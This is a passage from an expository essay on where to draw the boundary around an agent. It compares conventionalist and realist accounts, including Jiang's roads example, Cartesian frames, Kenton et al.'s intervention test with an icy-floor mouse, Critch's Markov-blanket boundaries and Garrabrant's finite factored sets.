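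### When the line changes the best policy

Moving the boundary can also change which policy is best. Jiang proves this with an example, restated here with roads and boxes. A player takes one of two roads, each leading to two boxes, one of which holds a prize. The prize is in the left-hand box 60 per cent of the time on the first road and 90 per cent of the time on the second. A sign at the end of each road identifies the box with the prize, but the player's eyesight is too poor to read it.

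If the player's eyes count as part of the agent, the environment sends the agent the sign. The best policy is to obey it, which always wins, so it doesn't matter which road the agent takes. If the eyes count as part of the environment, the agent receives only a blur, and the best policy is to take the second road and open the left-hand box, which wins 90 per cent of the time. Watching an expert who can read the sign would teach this player nothing about which road to take, because the expert has no reason to prefer either.

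Jiang also points out that the average winnings of any *fixed* policy are the same wherever the boundary is drawn, since anyone can run the policy and count the prizes. The boundary affects which policy is best only by changing which policies are considered.

Some boundaries are also mathematically legitimate but useless in practice, because they set a standard that no real agent could meet. Any environment with random events has an equivalent description in which all the randomness is hidden in the initial state and everything afterwards is deterministic. The ideal agent for that boundary would know the result of every coin toss in advance. Jiang notes that a learning method aimed at this ideal fails for ordinary agents, which can't observe the hidden state.

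### How much of the mathematics frames supply

Abel and his co-authors call their argument purely philosophical and leave a precise mathematics of reference frames to future work. Cartesian frames already supply part of that mathematics. They represent a boundary exactly, and the theory has operations for moving choices across the boundary and for changing the level of detail.

Cartesian frames capture much less of the other three conditions. A frame assumes that the agent's options are its own, so it can't be used to test whether the agent is the source of its actions. Frames also leave out goals and what the agent actually does, although *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests adding both later. Observability comes closest to adaptation, but it concerns only how an agent *could* respond.

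In physics, there are rules for converting measurements from one reference frame to another, and some quantities, called invariants, are the same for all observers. The two frames for the person with the stick have a more limited invariant. The agent controls the light in only one of them, but both contain a lit world and a dark one, so neither light nor darkness is inevitable in either frame. Nobody has yet found a comparable invariant for agency.

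### Agents as useful compressions

A milder form of conventionalism holds that people should choose a model of an agent by how well it serves their purpose. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) treats descriptions of agents as compressions, which replace detail with a short model that still predicts what matters. The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires.

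Hallgren's main example is the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. It first spreads through the whole maze and then withdraws from the routes that don't help. A control theorist can model it as a network of tubes in which the density $\rho_i$ of living material in tube $i$ changes according to

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha(\rho_i^* - \rho_i) + \beta \sum_{j} (\rho_j - \rho_i).$$

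The first term pulls each tube towards a target density $\rho_i^*$, which depends on the food available. The second lets material flow between neighbouring tubes. The model has feedback, but it has no plan and no memory beyond the present state.

A developmental biologist instead treats regions of the cell as small agents that sense food and coordinate with their neighbours. A computer scientist sees a search algorithm running on a physical medium. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that the mould is an agent, because it has no working memory and no representation of a goal. Hallgren concludes that none of these models is simply wrong, since each captures something useful for a different purpose.

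Compression allows several good models of one system, but the models also make different predictions, which limits how conventional the choice between them can be. The control theorist's model has no memory, so it implies that the mould will not improve with practice. If the mould solved the same maze faster on each attempt, and the experimenters had removed every chemical trace of the earlier attempts, that model would be wrong, whatever purpose it served.

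Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if assuming it has an objective makes its behaviour much shorter to describe. This definition has trouble with a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because assuming an objective can't make the description of that choice any shorter. It also considers only what a system does, not what it would have done in other conditions, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe looks like an excellent agent for stopping water.

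### Changing the world to see what adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises both objections and proposes a test based on intervention instead. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

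Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse aims left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it aimed for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

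If the mouse aims left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter can change the ice or the usual place of the cheese, then give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

| Chance of going where it aims | Chance that cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it aims right | Chance of cheese if it aims left | Better aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
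| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Let $D$ be the direction the mouse aims in, $X$ the square it reaches and $U$ whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a *mechanism*, written with a tilde, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. $\tilde{X}$ is the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde{U}$ is the rule for placing the cheese, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's own decision rule. The causal graph is

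$$D \to X \to U, \qquad\qquad \tilde{X} \to \tilde{D} \leftarrow \tilde{U},$$

with a further arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. Experiments reveal the arrows between mechanisms, and then which variable is the decision and which is the goal:

1. Change the ice while holding the cheese rule fixed, then change the cheese rule while holding the ice fixed. The mouse's decision rule responds to both changes, which gives the two arrows into $\tilde{D}$.
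2. Deliver the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Nothing in the graph lies beyond the cheese, so no such experiment can show that the cheese is a means to something else. $U$ is therefore the goal.
3. Make the mouse's position independent of its aim. The mouse now stops responding to the cheese rule as well. It had been adapting because of what its aim would bring about, so $D$ is a decision.

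Kenton and his co-authors prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions, some of them strong. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which real mice don't do. Another is that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects, which comes close to assuming what the procedure is meant to determine. The procedure also counts a person and a robot that share a single goal as one agent, and it can overlook an agent whose action doesn't affect its own payoff.

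### The thermostat and the stick

The thermostat shows how much the result of this test still depends on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still turns on the cooler whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, though the device alone is not.

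The choice of variables matters too. In another of their examples, a designer's blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the modeller leaves out the readings. Kenton and his co-authors accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame, and Abel and his co-authors cite this as evidence for their own position.

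The example of the person with the stick gives a similar result. Suppose the graph has separate variables for the movements of the hand and the stick's tip. If an experimenter swaps the straight stick for a bent one, and the person has time to practise, the person will move the hand differently. The hand's movement is therefore a decision, while the tip's movement is an ordinary effect because the stick does not adapt to anything. But if the modeller leaves the hand out of the graph, the tip's movement becomes the decision.

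These answers are compatible. In the graph without the hand, the mechanism for the tip includes everything the person does to move it, so it differs from the mechanism in the fuller graph. Once someone has chosen the variables, experiments determine the answer, so a graph can be wrong. Kenton and his co-authors illustrate this with a type of learning program in which an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* scores them. The actor follows the critic's scores, and the critic tries to predict rewards. A detailed graph contains two agents with different goals, and a coarser one contains a single agent that seeks reward. Both are accurate. A third graph treats the actor as a passive mechanism and wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence its rewards.

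Kenton and his co-authors also limit which variables a modeller may use. Each variable must have a clear procedure for measuring it and for setting it, and no value of one variable may logically exclude a value of another. A modeller can therefore include the stick as a variable, but not something defined only as whatever makes a theory true. These rules still allow many different lists of variables, and if the list is coarse enough, an agent can be missing from the model.

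### Boundaries that limit the flow of information

Another realist proposal defines the boundary by patterns of influence. In a statistical model, a *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once the values of those variables are known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Andrew Critch adapts this idea to living systems in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. His examples include cell membranes, garden fences and national borders.

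Critch divides the state of the world at each time into four parts. The *viscera* $V$ are the inside of the system, and the environment $E$ is everything outside it. The boundary between them has an active part $A$, which the viscera mainly control, and a passive part $P$, which the environment mainly controls. For a thermostat, $V$ could be the circuit, $A$ the relay that switches the heater, $P$ the temperature sensor and $E$ the rest of the room.

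A perfect boundary requires two conditional independences. Given the present state of the system, including its sensor, the environment must give no further information about the system's next circuit state and action. Given the present state of the environment and the boundary, the viscera must give no further information about what happens next outside or at the sensor. Critch measures failures of these conditions as *infiltration* and *exfiltration*. At each step they are

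$$\text{infiltration} = I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\ E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t),$$

$$\text{exfiltration} = I(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1};\ V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information given the variables after the bar. Critch combines the steps into one figure, for example by averaging. If the room affects the thermostat only through its sensor, infiltration is zero. Now suppose that damp air, which the sensor can't detect, always closes the relay and dry air always opens it. If damp and dry are equally likely at every step, whatever came before, infiltration is one bit per step.

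Critch also requires the boundary and viscera together to make decisions that maintain these conditions. Formally, some rule that takes only $V$, $A$ and $P$ as inputs must keep predicting the system's next state and action accurately. This is possible only if infiltration stays low, so a system that wrecks its own boundary soon stops qualifying.

This seems too lenient as a test of agency. An undisturbed rock also keeps its inside separate from its surroundings, and a rule such as "stay much as you are" predicts it very well. Critch avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic, but the formal conditions don't clearly distinguish living systems from nonliving ones either.

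A more serious difficulty is that infiltration depends on a probability distribution over histories. A deterministic world with a known starting state has only one possible history, so all mutual information is zero and every way of dividing the world has a perfect boundary. Even with some uncertainty, a distribution in which nobody ever fires a bullet contains no evidence about whether a wall would stop one. Finding out requires an intervention, or at least a distribution that covers what an intervention would do.

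For the person with the stick, the conditions allow more than one boundary. If the dark room is also silent, the far wall affects the person only through the stick, and the stick affects the person only through the hand. A boundary at the skin and one that includes the stick can therefore both have little infiltration. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) accept this result in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, where they use Markov blankets to argue that the mind has nested boundaries at several scales, some of which extend to objects in the environment. This position is realist but has no single correct line. It still rules out some lines, such as one that puts half of the person's brain in the environment, because that half affects the other directly.

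### Deriving the variables instead of assuming them

Both realist proposals start with variables that somebody has chosen. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) tries to avoid assuming such variables. Judea Pearl's methods can often infer what causes what from statistics, but Garrabrant points out that the results depend heavily on the list of variables, which may be wrong even when the reasoning from it is flawless.

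Garrabrant starts instead with a finite set of outcomes. A variable is a partition of this set. For example, "is the room cold?" divides the outcomes into those where the room is cold and those where it isn't. A *factorization* is a set of variables, called factors, in which every combination of answers corresponds to exactly one outcome. Each factor must have at least two possible answers.

Take four outcomes, according to whether a room is cold or warm when a thermostat takes a reading, and whether the heater is then on or off. Three yes-or-no questions split these outcomes evenly:

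- Is the room cold?
- Is the heater on?
- Is the heater's setting right, meaning on if the room is cold and off if it is warm?

The answers to any two of these questions determine the outcome, and therefore the answer to the third, so each of the three pairs is a factorization. The only other factorization has a single factor, the question of which of the four outcomes occurred. A set of eight outcomes has 1,681 factorizations and a set of 16 has more than 180 billion, but a set with a prime number of outcomes has only the single-factor one.

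The choice of factors determines an order in time. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factors. In Garrabrant's theory the factors are statistically independent, so orthogonal variables are independent too. His main theorem extends this to conditional independence, so one can test a proposed factorization against data.

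Suppose the room is cold at 30 per cent of readings, and the thermostat sets the heater correctly 90 per cent of the time whether the room is cold or warm. The heater is then on at $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 34$ per cent of readings.

| Pair of questions | Chance that both answers are yes | Chance if they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Room cold, setting right | 0.27 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
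| Room cold, heater on | 0.27 | 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 |
| Heater on, setting right | 0.27 | 0.34 × 0.9 = 0.306 |

Of these pairs, only "room cold" and "setting right" are independent, so they are the natural factors. The single-factor description also fits, since it fits any probabilities, but under it the independence is a coincidence. With the two factors, the history of "room cold" contains only that factor, while the history of "heater on" contains both, so the temperature comes before the heater's setting. Nobody had to supply this order or decide in advance that "heater on" was less basic than "setting right".

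The method finds variables and their order, but not agents. A puddle that is frozen at 90 per cent of cold readings and 10 per cent of warm ones would produce the same figures as the thermostat. The modeller would still need a test like the one for the mouse to tell the two apart. The modeller also chooses the set of outcomes, and if those outcomes leave out the heater, the method can't find anything about it. Factored sets therefore reduce what the modeller has to assume, but don't eliminate it.

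### What evidence could decide between them

Both sides accept that some divisions predict better than others. Abel et al. suggest predictive power as a principle for choosing reference frames, and Kenton et al. look for divisions that still predict well when someone changes the world. The two sides disagree about whether predictive success is evidence about the system itself or only shows that the model is useful.

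The thermostat example suggests that where to draw the line around an agent often depends on what people want to predict. If someone secretly replaces the heater with a cooler, a model of the device alone correctly predicts that the room will be too cold an hour later. A model that includes the building's engineers will probably predict next month's temperature better, because the engineers will notice the problem and fix it. The right line depends on the time span, which supports Abel's claim that agency can only be judged relative to a frame. Neither line is arbitrary, though, because a prediction of next month's temperature based on the first would probably be wrong.

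The evidence for realism would be stronger if methods with different assumptions found the same boundary in a system that nobody had already divided up. For instance, researchers could give detailed measurements of a slime mould to three programs, one that looks for adaptation to interventions, one for low infiltration and one for factors. If all three drew nearly the same line, and that line predicted the results of new interventions, it would be hard to call it a convention. If the programs kept finding different lines that predicted equally well, however many experiments the researchers added, conventionalism would look much stronger. Kenton and his co-authors worked with systems whose structure they already knew, so their results don't yet provide this evidence.
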